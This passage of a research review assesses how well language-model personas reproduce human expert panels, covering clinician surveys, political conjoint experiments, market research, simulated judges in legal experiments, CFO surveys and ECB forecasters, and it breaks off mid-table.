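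The human and simulated panels differed more in their internal agreement than in their verdicts. On the section about what builds families' trust, the three humans had a first-round kappa of only 0.20, and their scores imply that they were unanimous on just four of ten items. The simulated panel's kappa was 0.74. In the abstract they originally submitted, Boone and colleagues reported a single kappa for humans and simulated experts combined, which was 0.84 for the whole family questionnaire in that round. With 15 simulated experts and three humans, only three of the 153 pairs of raters consist of two humans, so disagreement among the humans could hardly affect the combined figure. In the published paper, they report the panels separately and caution that personas run on the same model are not independent experts. The study also had no control without personas, so it could not show what the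 personas added.

### What a majority answer leaves out

Very few professionals may give the majority answer to every question. If nephrologists' answers to different questions were unrelated, only about one in 2,000 would give the most common answer to all 11. The answers are probably related, but the majority answers alone don't show how, for instance whether doctors who accept a high blood pressure also accept a low platelet count.

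The majority view in a small panel may differ from that of physicians overall. If 60% of all physicians favour one answer, a majority of a randomly chosen panel of five will still favour the other 32% of the time. Adjusting a model to that panel would move it towards the minority view. In the autonomy study, the physicians' kappa implies that they disagreed on roughly 8 to 13 of the 44 cases. A model that sided with two physicians against three received the same mark as one that contradicted all five.

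Using a single expert's answers is riskier still. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of how models judge cancer treatment recommendations, one oncologist agreed with the reference labels in all 50 reviewed cases and another in only 34. The second agreed on 19 of the 20 cases labelled as lacking support, but on only one of the ten labelled as having too little information. The researchers suggest that the two may have differed partly in how strictly they applied the label definitions.

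*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements of AI answers to health questions. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Consistent differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and the grading criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes physicians' different reactions to particular cases as well as random inconsistency. Personas written to be generally strict or lenient would therefore reproduce very little of this variation.

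Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a case more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. A panel may therefore split because its members pictured different patients, as could easily happen with the one-sentence kidney vignettes, and the majority answer would not show this either.

A fairer benchmark is how well professionals agree with one another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) used this benchmark to test newer models that graded answers to clinical cases. The best model for each task reached the physicians' level of agreement on three of five tasks. On a set of cases about managing patients, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 84% of the time, while physicians agreed with one another 95% of the time.

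Even perfect agreement with clinicians would show only that a model answers as they do, not that its answers are correct. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) illustrates this with a dataset on which GPT-4.1 and clinicians often disagreed. Depending on who was right in the disputed cases, the clinicians could be 87.6% accurate and GPT-4.1 66.2%, or GPT-4.1 could be 100% accurate and the clinicians 78.5%. A simulated panel does need to match clinicians' answers, but it has to reproduce the minority's answers as well as the majority's.

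Medical educators have long had a way to give minority answers some weight. The script concordance test, which Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, describe, assesses clinical reasoning in ambiguous situations by comparing a candidate's answers with those of a panel of experts. Under a common scoring rule, an answer earns

$$\text{credit}(a) = \frac{n_a}{n_{\max}},$$

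where $n_a$ is the number of experts who chose answer $a$ and $n_{\max}$ the number who chose the most popular one. If ten experts chose "probably yes" and five chose "unsure", a candidate who answers "unsure" gets half a point.

This works for judging one candidate but not a simulated panel, because 100 simulated doctors who all gave the most popular answer would receive full marks. A panel has to be compared with the full distribution of real answers, which requires many respondents per question. The kidney survey has over 1,000 respondents. HealthBench typically has two physicians per case, which is enough to detect a disagreement but not to estimate what share of physicians hold each view.

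## Six conjoint experiments repeated with simulated respondents

Because each respondent in a conjoint experiment makes several choices, researchers can compare real and simulated panels in unusual detail, from overall preferences to individual decisions. In September 2026, Hung and colleagues reported the results of using five models to repeat six published political science experiments. Most of the original respondents were members of the public, but in three of the 13 experimental setups they were legislators.

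The results are still relevant to professional panels because researchers use the same method with professionals. *Physician Preferences for Universal Routine Depression Screening for Adolescents in Primary Care*, for example, used a discrete choice experiment, a type of conjoint experiment, to measure which features of a screening programme would make a national sample of physicians more likely to screen.

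### One simulated respondent for each real one

Four of the six experiments were about climate migration, international climate agreements, immigration and new housing, and the other two were about male and female political candidates. One of the candidate experiments had six setups, because both voters and legislators chose between candidates for city council, Congress and governor. Each experiment contained about 7,000 to 34,000 choices.

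For every original respondent, Hung and colleagues wrote a persona with the same background, such as a 35-year-old man in California with a college education, a middle income and centrist politics. They then showed the model the same pairs of options that the real respondent had seen. The housing data did not include the pairs, which makes that comparison less reliable. In the immigration experiment, each pair showed two applicants who differed in up to nine attributes, and the model had to choose one, rate both and explain its choice. The researchers do not report a control without personas.

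The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all far behind the current frontier. The researchers avoided advanced reasoning models because they cost more and might deliberate over choices that people would make quickly. They ran every setup at a temperature of 0.5 and repeated four of the experiments at 0 and 1, for 165 runs in total.

### From choice shares to individual choices

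| What the test compares | Passing mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for each attribute level | Hellinger distance below 0.3 and correlation above 0.7 | Every model passed in all 13 setups |
| Complete profiles chosen | No significant difference | 121 of 165 runs failed |
| Each respondent's own choices | Weighted F1 score above 0.7 | No run passed |
| Signs of the AMCEs | More than 70% agree | Most runs passed or came close |
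| Pattern of the AMCEs | Correlation above 0.7 | Good in two experiments, mixed in the rest |
| Size of the AMCEs | Typical gap below 0.05 | Many runs failed |
| AMCEs inside the human 95% confidence intervals | More than 70% | Few runs passed |

The first test compares marginal shares, meaning how the chosen options divide among the levels of each attribute (55% women and 45% men, for example). For one attribute, the Hellinger distance is

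$$H = \sqrt{1-\sum_m \sqrt{p_m q_m}},$$

where $p_m$ and $q_m$ are the real and simulated shares of level $m$. It is 0 for identical shares and 1 for shares with no overlap. A limit of 0.3 is very generous. If real respondents chose women 50% of the time and simulated ones did so 85% of the time, the distance would be only 0.27. With two equally common levels, those shares correspond to AMCEs of 0 and 0.70.

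The correlation test is not much stricter. Hung and colleagues calculated one correlation across the levels of all attributes, and a level's share depends heavily on how many levels its attribute has. Two sexes will get about 50% each, and ten countries about 10% each. Suppose the real shares are 55% and 45% for the sexes and range evenly from 7% to 13% for the countries. A panel that tossed a coin for every choice would have expected shares of 50% and 10%, which correlate with the real ones at 0.98. It would pass both parts of the test, so the fact that the models always passed is weak evidence that they had realistic preferences.

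The second test compares complete profiles, such as a female teacher from Canada who speaks fluent English. Hung and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total change needed to turn the profiles that real respondents chose into those that simulated respondents chose. The change is larger when more attributes differ between two profiles. A run passed if chance could explain the distance, but most runs failed.

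Even some of the passes mean little, because when an experiment has many attributes, nearly every profile is unique and the test may miss real differences. All five models passed in one of the candidate experiments at a temperature of 0.5, but more than 99.9% of its profiles appeared only once. All five failed in the climate agreement experiment, which provides the clearest test because each profile appeared about 12 times on average.

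In the experiment with legislators, only Llama 3.2 passed this test for all six setups, and only at a temperature of 0.5. Yet at that temperature it predicted individual choices less well than the other models. A small model that chose almost at random could produce both results, because real choices are also spread widely over the profiles. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports a related conflict in newer models, where a better match with individuals can come with a worse match to the overall distribution.

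Hung and colleagues scored predictions of individual choices with a weighted F1 score, which is close to the share of choices predicted correctly when respondents choose both options about equally often. In the setups where the data allowed the calculation, no run reached 0.7.

This threshold is hard to reach because people answer inconsistently. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) asked Americans which of two invented life stories they would prefer for themselves. When about 2,000 of them saw one of the pairs again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. According to the researchers' statistical model, someone who always knew which story most people truly preferred would still predict only about 71% of the choices. A score below 0.7 therefore rules out treating simulated respondents as copies of individuals, but the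 model could still provide a good deal of information about the group.

### Right direction, wrong size

Comparing AMCEs shows whether simulated respondents would lead a researcher to the same conclusions as human ones. The simulated AMCEs generally had the same sign as the human ones at rates near or above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. For climate agreements and immigration, the two sets of AMCEs were also strongly correlated, so the attributes that mattered most to people tended to matter most in the simulation. The correlations were much weaker for climate migration in the United States and for one of the candidate experiments.

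To measure the typical gap, Hung and colleagues used the root mean squared error,

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\hat\beta_m^{\,\text{sim}}-\hat\beta_m^{\,\text{real}}\right)^2},$$

where $\hat\beta_m$ is the estimated AMCE of level $m$ and $M$ the number of levels. They set the limit at 0.05, the size of a typical human effect, but many runs still failed. The errors were especially large for climate agreements, despite the excellent agreement on signs. They were smaller and steadier for immigration, but no run passed there either.

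Few runs had 70% of their AMCEs inside the human confidence intervals. A second human sample of the same size would have about 83% inside on average, since both samples contain random error.

Results for subgroups were even less reliable. In the experiment with voters and legislators, the signs mostly agreed but the sizes did not. In one analysis of homeowners and renters in the housing experiment, the median correlation was negative, although the missing pairs may have contributed to this.

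### Matching shares with the wrong trade-off

A simulated panel can match every marginal share and every AMCE and still misrepresent how respondents combine attributes. In an invented example, physicians choose between two treatments for a patient with an incurable disease. Each treatment adds either 12 or 3 months of life, and the patient receives it either at home or in hospital. All four combinations are equally common. The table shows how often the physicians choose each one when it appears.

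| Treatment | Real physicians | Simulated physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months, at home | 80% | 70% |
| 12 months, in hospital | 40% | 50% |
| 3 months, at home | 40% | 50% |
| 3 months, in hospital | 40% | 30% |

In both panels, respondents choose treatments that add 12 months 60% of the time on average and those that add 3 months 40% of the time. They also choose treatment at home 60% of the time on average and treatment in hospital 40% of the time. Both panels therefore have an AMCE of 0.20 for longer survival and 0.20 for treatment at home.

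But the real physicians only favour a treatment that has both advantages. The figures in their column fit a panel that would choose such a treatment over any other 90% of the time and have no preference among the other three. For a patient who has to be in hospital anyway, that panel would be indifferent between 12 months and 3 months. The simulated physicians value each advantage separately, and their figures fit a panel that would choose the 12 months 70% of the time in that case. The AMCEs are identical for the real and simulated physicians, so a researcher who compared only those would miss this difference.

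Hung and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when models give the most typical response to each feature. A model might get the average preference for skilled immigrants right but miss how people trade skill off against country of origin. The same kind of error could go unnoticed in the ValuePrism profiles of physicians' ethical values, because their formula adds the effects of the four values and has no terms for combinations of them.

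### Changing the model and changing the temperature

Hung and colleagues also tested whether the simulated AMCEs depended on the researcher's choice of model and temperature. For each attribute level, they calculated a stability ratio,

$$R = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} SE_g^2}},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation between settings after removing sampling error, $G$ is the number of settings and $SE_g$ is the standard error in setting $g$. A ratio above 1 means that the choice of setting moves the estimate more than ordinary sampling error does.

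Suppose five models give AMCEs of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.14, each with a standard error of 0.015. The variance between these estimates is 0.00225. Subtracting the sampling variance (0.015² = 0.000225) leaves 0.002025, so $\tau$ is 0.045 and $R$ is 3. A researcher who used only the last model would report a 95% confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.17, which excludes the average of the five estimates, 0.08.

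In all six experiments, many ratios for the choice of model were above 1, some far above. Temperature had much less effect, and its median ratio was near zero in the experiment with voters and legislators. This is probably because a model that strongly favours one of two options will usually choose it at any of the three temperatures, whereas another model may favour the other option.

The temperature results are somewhat uncertain because many of the confidence intervals for these ratios included 1. The researchers also dropped a planned temperature of 1.5 after GPT-4o began producing hundreds of lines of incoherent text, so the finding covers only the ordinary range of settings.

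A model that answers consistently may still disagree with other models. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered two survey questions ten times for each of 340 personas. Their repeated answers were almost identical, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.97, while GPT-5.4-mini reached only 0.60 and 0.77. Hung and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of model is a larger risk than variation between repeated runs. Repeating a survey with one very consistent model would hide this risk by making the results look dependable. No model was consistently the best across their experiments, so always picking the same one would not avoid the problem.

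### More favourable results from market research

Companies use conjoint experiments to estimate willingness to pay, which is the amount of money that would have the same effect on customers' choices as a product feature:

$$\mathrm{WTP} = -\frac{\beta_{\text{feature}}}{\beta_{\text{price}}}.$$

*Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2023) was an early and influential attempt to estimate willingness to pay with simulated customers. In a pilot study with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, fluoride in toothpaste had a coefficient of 1.647 and each extra dollar a coefficient of −0.484. Dividing the first by the absolute value of the second gives a willingness to pay of $3.40 for fluoride, close to the $3.27 found in an earlier survey of 401 people.

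The larger studies that followed were less encouraging. In 2024, Brand and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with new samples of about 300 people each. The model's responses now implied a value of $8.20 for fluoride, compared with $2.60 for people, and a positive value for pancake-flavoured toothpaste, which people would have paid about $7 to avoid. The estimates for laptop storage and memory were better, at 64% to 90% of the human ones. For a hypothetical laptop with a built-in projector, GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimate was $1,074 and GPT-4o's was $333. GPT-4o's was close to the human figure, but a company without human data could not have known which estimate to trust.

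Adding customers' incomes to the prompts produced exaggerated differences between income groups. People earning less than $50,000 valued an extra gigabyte of memory at $17.80, and those earning more than $150,000 valued it at $19.40. The simulated respondents' values were −$4.40 and $99.60.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on an earlier human survey corrected the sign of the estimate for pancake toothpaste and brought the projector estimate close to the human one. But training on laptop choices made most estimates for tablets worse, and it did not help the model reproduce differences between customer groups. In their October 2025 abstract, Brand and colleagues called the estimates "realistic and comparable to estimates from human studies". In the April 2026 revision, they described them as "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed" and recommended using language models to supplement human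 studies, not replace them. *Large Language Models for Market Research*, published in *Marketing Science*, also warns that substituting simulated data for human data introduces bias, and proposes combining the two.

Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, gave GPT-5.1 much more information about each customer. They collected up to 1,000 posts and comments from each of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors. Before the model answered a question as one of these people, a search system retrieved relevant passages from that person's posts.

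To test these simulated customers, the researchers found 163 posts in which a user stated a preference between two versions of one feature, such as two types of screen. They gave the model only the user's earlier posts and had it predict the preference. They report an accuracy of 87.73%, or 143 correct predictions, but they also give the number as 149, which would be 91.4%. Both figures are far above the 50% expected from guessing. However, a model might also beat 50% by always predicting the version that forum members generally prefer, and the researchers do not report how accurate that would have been.

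The 200 simulated customers then made 16 choices each between complete monitors. Screen type mattered most to them (32.9% of total importance), followed by resolution (29.2%). Xuan and colleagues consider these results plausible, but they did not ask the 200 real users to make the same choices. The accuracy figure comes from questions about one feature at a time, so it cannot show whether the model could predict how much resolution a person would give up for a better screen type.

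Abdel Haq and colleagues provide the strongest favourable evidence. The life stories in their experiment varied in income, length of life, hardship at work and other details, and GPT-5.4 judged the same 21,270 pairs of stories as the human sample. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time, while GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 66% of the time, or 68% when it reasoned before answering. The human results were still unpublished when the researchers tested the model, so it could not have learned them in training.

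The model also estimated how much income people would give up for a longer life and to avoid hardship at work. Without reasoning, its estimate was about 45% above the human one for a longer life and about 31% below it for avoiding hardship, but neither difference was statistically significant. With reasoning, the model predicted choices slightly better but overestimated the two values by about 127% and 75%. Telling GPT-5.4 about each respondent's background and attitudes did not meaningfully change its performance.

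### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement disappears when the studies are held to the same standard. Xuan and colleagues had no human conjoint results to compare with their simulation, so their study doesn't contradict Hung and colleagues on AMCEs. GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices better than other people did, but its 66% to 68% agreement would probably have failed Hung and colleagues' individual test too.

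Comparing trade-offs is also a more lenient test than comparing AMCEs, because answering carelessly some of the time shrinks all of people's AMCEs but leaves the ratio between any two unchanged. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people behaved as if they answered at random 30% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning. If both had the same preferences and an AMCE of 0.20 without random answers, the measured AMCE would be 0.14 for people and 0.18 for the model. That gap of 0.04 is most of the 0.05 that Hung and colleagues allowed, even though both groups would make the same trade-offs.

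Greater consistency could therefore explain why models got the signs right but the sizes wrong for climate agreements, though Hung and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, a simulation that badly overestimates both AMCEs might still give a usable estimate of how many months of life physicians would trade for treatment at home.

Contamination probably does not explain the gap between the two studies. The political science experiments had long been published, which should have helped the models match them, while the results on life preferences were new. Hung and colleagues regard their aggregate results as an upper bound because the experiments were already published, but that bound can only apply to the models they tested. Abdel Haq and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and o3 performed broadly like GPT-5.4, while GPT-4o mini, one of Hung and colleagues' five models, did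 worse.

The topics differed as well. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that, after removing inconsistent answers, on average 80% of people preferred the same life story in a pair. Questions with a clear majority are easier for models, as they were in the preventive care survey. No one has repeated the six political experiments with GPT-5.4 or a newer model, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the topic.

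### Simulated patients, but no simulated clinicians

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a conjoint or discrete choice experiment that compares simulated clinicians with real ones. The ValuePrism study comes closest, with its two-option cases and physician panel, but it did not vary case details at random. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) is a conjoint experiment in which models choose between five invented family doctors who differ in ratings, fees and six other attributes. It measures how models advise patients and does not simulate clinicians.

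Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, tested whether GPT-4 could predict patients' choices between treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. They used 50 synthetic patients, whose choices they generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 choices by one patient, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* extends the approach to kidney transplants and to patients with more varied preferences, again using synthetic data.

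A clinician version would also have to simulate a small group. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites an industry benchmark in which models became less accurate as the group they simulated became narrower. Giving the model each clinician's earlier choices might help, but in Cheng and colleagues' study GPT-4 was barely better than guessing with five earlier choices, at 53% accuracy. Its accuracy rose to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

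## Simulated judges, finance chiefs and forecasters

Legal scholars have run the kind of randomised comparison for judges that is still missing for clinicians. It builds on *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), an experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn asked US federal judges to decide an appeal from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and varied two features of the case.

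### One appeal in four versions

The case was real, with small changes. The defendant was an army chief who had given substantial support to another force, which attacked civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. On appeal, he argued that the law required "specific direction", meaning that he was guilty only if he had aimed his support at the crimes. The judges had about an hour to go through the trial judgment, the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the statute and one earlier appeal ruling before they upheld or reversed the conviction.

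Some judges received an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction. The others received a ruling that it was necessary, which supported reversal. Neither ruling was binding, but judges normally give such precedents weight. The defendant's character also varied. In one version he regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, and in the other he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Legally, his conduct after the war should have had no bearing on whether he had aided crimes during it.

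Law professors predicted in a survey that the precedent would affect judges' decisions more than the defendant's character would. Spamann and Klöhn detected no effect of the precedent, but the judges upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction far more often than the sympathetic defendant's. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) found that 91 students at elite US law schools instead followed the precedent and paid little attention to the defendant's character.

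In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) then gave the appeal to GPT-4o. They told the model it was an appeals judge at the tribunal but gave it no age, career or politics. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long to read with everything else, so GPT-4o summarised them first. It then decided each of the four versions 25 times at a temperature of 0.7. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

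| Defendant | Precedent supports | 31 judges | 91 students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o behaved much more like the students than like the judges. It upheld the conviction 98% of the time when the precedent supported doing so and 76% of the time when it didn't, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. A researcher who used it as a simulated panel would have concluded that judges follow precedent and ignore sympathy, the opposite of what the experiment with real judges found.

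But the human result rests on very few decisions. The percentages imply that only eight of the 31 judges reversed the conviction, and six of those eight had the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent against him. When the precedent supported reversal, the defendant's character hardly mattered. Three judges who voted to reverse gave reasons suggesting that they had meant to uphold. At least one of them must have had the version with six reversals, because the other three versions produced only two. These figures put the gap between the two defendants at 37 percentage points ([14 of 15] against [9 of 16] convictions upheld). If they count the votes as cast, correcting all three would reduce the gap to 31 or 18 points, depending on which versions those judges had. Spamann and Klöhn reported a gap of 45 percent, so they may have counted some decisions differently.

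### What judges leave out of their reasons

The judges wrote about the precedent, the statute and sometimes policy in their reasons, but none mentioned the defendant's character. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges, and never mentioned policy.

This suggests why a model might simulate judges badly even after reading many of their opinions. In an April 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, without access to what really motivates judges. The law professors' wrong prediction fits this explanation, since they also knew the official story well. Posner and Saran also suspect that developers' safety training makes models reluctant to depart from the law, but they did not test this.

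Contamination is unlikely to explain the difference between GPT-4o's results and the judges'. The judges' results had been public for years before GPT-4o existed, and a model that reproduced them from its training data should have matched the judges more closely.

### Prompting GPT-4o to decide like a judge

An appeals judge is supposed to get the law right, so the original prompt arguably encouraged the model to ignore sympathy. Posner and Saran therefore asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 US federal judges would uphold the conviction instead. The model answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth.

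This estimate was close overall, implying that 71% of judges would uphold the conviction, when 74% of the real judges did. But the real share ranged from 40% to 100% across the four versions, while the predictions barely changed. The gap between the predicted and real shares within each version averaged 23 points, up from 21. The model seems to have relied on the general tendency of appeals courts to uphold convictions, which would give a researcher an accurate average but no information about either factor in the experiment.

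Next, they told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. The average gap fell to 18 points, the best result of any prompt they tried, because the precedent no longer affected the model's decisions, just as it had not affected the judges'. The defendant's character, which had influenced the judges, still had no significant effect on the model. It often acknowledged his later work for reconciliation and then dismissed it as irrelevant.

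GPT-4o could describe other ways of judging. Posner and Saran had it read Lon Fuller's 1949 essay *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, in which five fictional judges with conflicting philosophies decide whether trapped cave explorers who ate a companion are guilty of murder. When asked how each judge would rule on the war crimes appeal, the model applied their philosophies reasonably well. But Posner and Saran (2025), in the working-paper version of *Judge AI*, reported "no success" in getting the model to act more like human judges.

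### Later models follow the law more strictly

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary case than a war crimes appeal. A woman was badly injured in a car accident, and a court valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

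The case had eight versions. The accident happened in either Wyoming or South Dakota, and both people involved lived in the other state. Some judges sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule applies the law of the place of the accident. Others sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where both people lived. The more sympathetic party was either the injured woman or the driver. This time sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges, and there was only weak evidence that the law affected them.

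Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated this experiment with GPT-5, again running each version 25 times, and then with seven other models. More capable models than any of these have since been released.

| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
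| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

The two models closest to the judges' overall rate were among the weakest, and one of them, GPT-4.1, reached that rate through a different pattern of decisions. It always followed the South Dakota standard and never followed the Wyoming rule. Averaged over the versions of the case, the judges followed the Wyoming rule about 77% of the time and the South Dakota standard about 45%.

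The judges chose Nebraska law, which has no cap, in 69% of cases, although it was correct in only 54%. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges departed from the law because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. That would be different from sympathy for her as a person, because even an unlikeable victim can deserve full compensation. Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o also tended to avoid the cap, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applied it whenever the law required it.

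Posner and Saran also doubt that all these departures were errors. The South Dakota standard lists several connections that a court may consider, and one judge argued that the accident, the rental car and the medical treatment all pointed to Kansas. If the standard permits either answer, GPT-5's perfect score on those versions means it gave the same answer every time to a question on which competent judges differ. That consistency might be welcome in a legal adviser, but it would make a simulated panel's answers vary less than those of real judges, a problem known as variance compression.

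Hu and colleagues found that more capable models were generally better at simulating people, but in Posner and Saran's experiment the most capable models were among the furthest from the human panel. The difference may come from the task, because they asked the models to decide the case rather than predict what a judge would do. Posner and Saran have not published a test of newer models with the prediction prompt that failed for GPT-4o.

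### Finance chiefs and their earlier answers

The simulated judges had no information about any particular real judge, but Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, could supply a good deal about each person they simulated. They used a quarterly survey of chief financial officers (CFOs) run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve Banks, in which many of the same people answer repeatedly. Their sample contains 6,075 answers from CFOs at 1,218 public companies between 2002 and 2025. For each answer, GPT-5.4 played the same CFO on the same date and rated the CFO's optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100.

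The prompt described the person and the company in up to 12 fields, including name, industry, revenue, number of employees and share of sales abroad. It also listed up to 12 of the person's answers from the previous three years, their average and the model's own earlier predictions for that person. In one example, a CFO had answered 55, 58 and 60 during 2023, and the model had predicted 54.3, 56.7 and 59. The model then had to give an answer for February 2024. Its instructions were to treat the earlier answers as strong evidence of the person's usual level of optimism unless newer information clearly pointed elsewhere.

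GPT-5.4 could search the web for company reports and economic news, but Graham and colleagues told it to ignore everything after the survey date. Such instructions often fail when later facts affect an answer only indirectly, as the tests on the Tokyo Olympics showed. The researchers therefore checked the survey of early 2020, with a cutoff of 14 February, just before the pandemic shut down much of the economy. The simulated CFOs were no gloomier than in the preceding quarters, which suggests that later events did not affect their answers. But this is only one quarter, and the researchers accept that they cannot rule out an indirect influence.

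Other results make it unlikely that knowledge of later events explains the predictions. Information about a coming recession could lead a model to predict more pessimistic answers from every CFO in that quarter, but it would not reveal which of them was the most pessimistic. GPT-5.4 predicted differences between CFOs who answered in the same quarter. Gemma 4, an open-weight model that ran without web search, did almost as well. The survey's organisers have never published the individual answers, so neither model could have memorised them.

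### What the earlier answers added

GPT-5.4's predictions explained 27% of the variation in the CFOs' answers. The figure was 10% for CFOs with no earlier answers in the prompt, 33% for those with one to three and 49% for those with more than three. Because these groups contain different people, Graham and colleagues also tested six versions of the prompt on the same 3,594 answers.

| Information in the prompt | Variation explained |
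|---|---|
| Company profile | 9.5% |
| Web search | 9.5% |
| Company profile and web search | 9.6% |
| Earlier answers | 30.8% |
| Earlier answers and company profile | 35.7% |
| All three | 37.5% |

Adding the person's earlier answers to a prompt that already had the company profile and web search gained 27.9 percentage points. Adding the profile and web search to a prompt that already had the earlier answers gained 6.7 points, about a quarter as much.

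The company profile may account for little of even the 9.5%. Web search without a profile did equally well, and combining the two brought almost no improvement. All three prompts included the survey date, from which a model could infer the general economic mood. Graham and colleagues do not report results for a prompt with only the date, which would have served as the no-persona control.

The earlier answers also restored much of the spread. Among CFOs who answered in the same quarter, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was on average 75% of that of the human answers. It was 26% for first-time respondents and 90% for those with earlier answers. A company's industry and size evidently had little effect on how optimistic the model made each CFO.

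Pooling all years hides part of this compression. Over the whole sample, the simulated answers had a standard deviation of 16.2, close to the human 17.6. The simulated average swung more from quarter to quarter than the human average (9.5 compared with 6.7), which partly made up for the lower disagreement within each quarter.

### Prediction or repetition

A model given a person's earlier answers could predict the next one fairly well by repeating the last. To check for this, Graham and colleagues took CFOs who had also answered in the previous quarter and regressed their new answers on both the model's predictions and their previous answers. The predictions still helped to explain the new answers, so the model was doing more than copying.

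But the model had seen up to 12 earlier answers and their average, while the regression controlled for only one earlier answer. Suppose a CFO usually answers about 60 but answered 75 last quarter. The average of several answers would probably predict the next one better than the 75 would, and calculating it requires no understanding of the company or the economy. Graham and colleagues do not report how well that average predicts on its own. The comparison would be worth making, because Ahn and colleagues found that a simple regression on people's earlier answers beat a language model.

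The percentages above also depend on a statistical adjustment. To calculate them, the researchers fitted a line relating the simulated answers to the real ones, which corrects for predictions that are too low or too far apart. Someone who used the simulated answers directly would have a typical error given by

$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2 = (\bar s - \bar h)^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_h^2 - 2r\sigma_s\sigma_h,$$

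where $\bar s$ and $\bar h$ are the simulated and human means, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_h$ the standard deviations and $r$ the correlation. The published means are 56.6 and 60.1, and the correlation is about 0.52, the square root of 0.27. The typical error is therefore about 17.0 points. Predicting the overall human average for every CFO would give an error of 17.6 points, and the fitted line reduces it to about 15.1. Nearly all of the model's advantage thus depends on having real answers with which to adjust its predictions, although the overall average would not have been known in advance either.

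The results were better for groups than for individuals. The average simulated answer and a consumer confidence index together explained 72% of the quarter-to-quarter variation in the CFOs' average optimism, compared with only 32% for consumer confidence and professional forecasts of economic growth. For individual CFOs, the method worked about as well for optimism about their own companies (24%) but much less well for expected revenue growth (7%).

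Graham and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to the human survey. The method works poorly for companies that have never taken part, and it would probably get worse if CFOs stopped answering, because the model would have no recent answers to build on.

### 2,368 forecasters with nearly the same forecast

The European Central Bank (ECB) also surveys professionals every quarter. About 56 economic forecasters per round predict inflation, economic growth and unemployment in the euro area. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, simulated 50 rounds of this survey, from 2013 to 2025, with GPT-4o. They filtered PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million short descriptions of experts, down to 2,368 personas with relevant knowledge. In each round, they gave every persona the latest economic data, the ECB's most recent policy statement and the median forecasts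 from the previous round.

The next table compares the typical error of the two panels' median forecasts from 2013 to 2023 and the standard deviation of the forecasts within each panel, all in percentage points.

| Forecast | Error, real panel | Error, simulated panel | Spread, real panel | Spread, simulated panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
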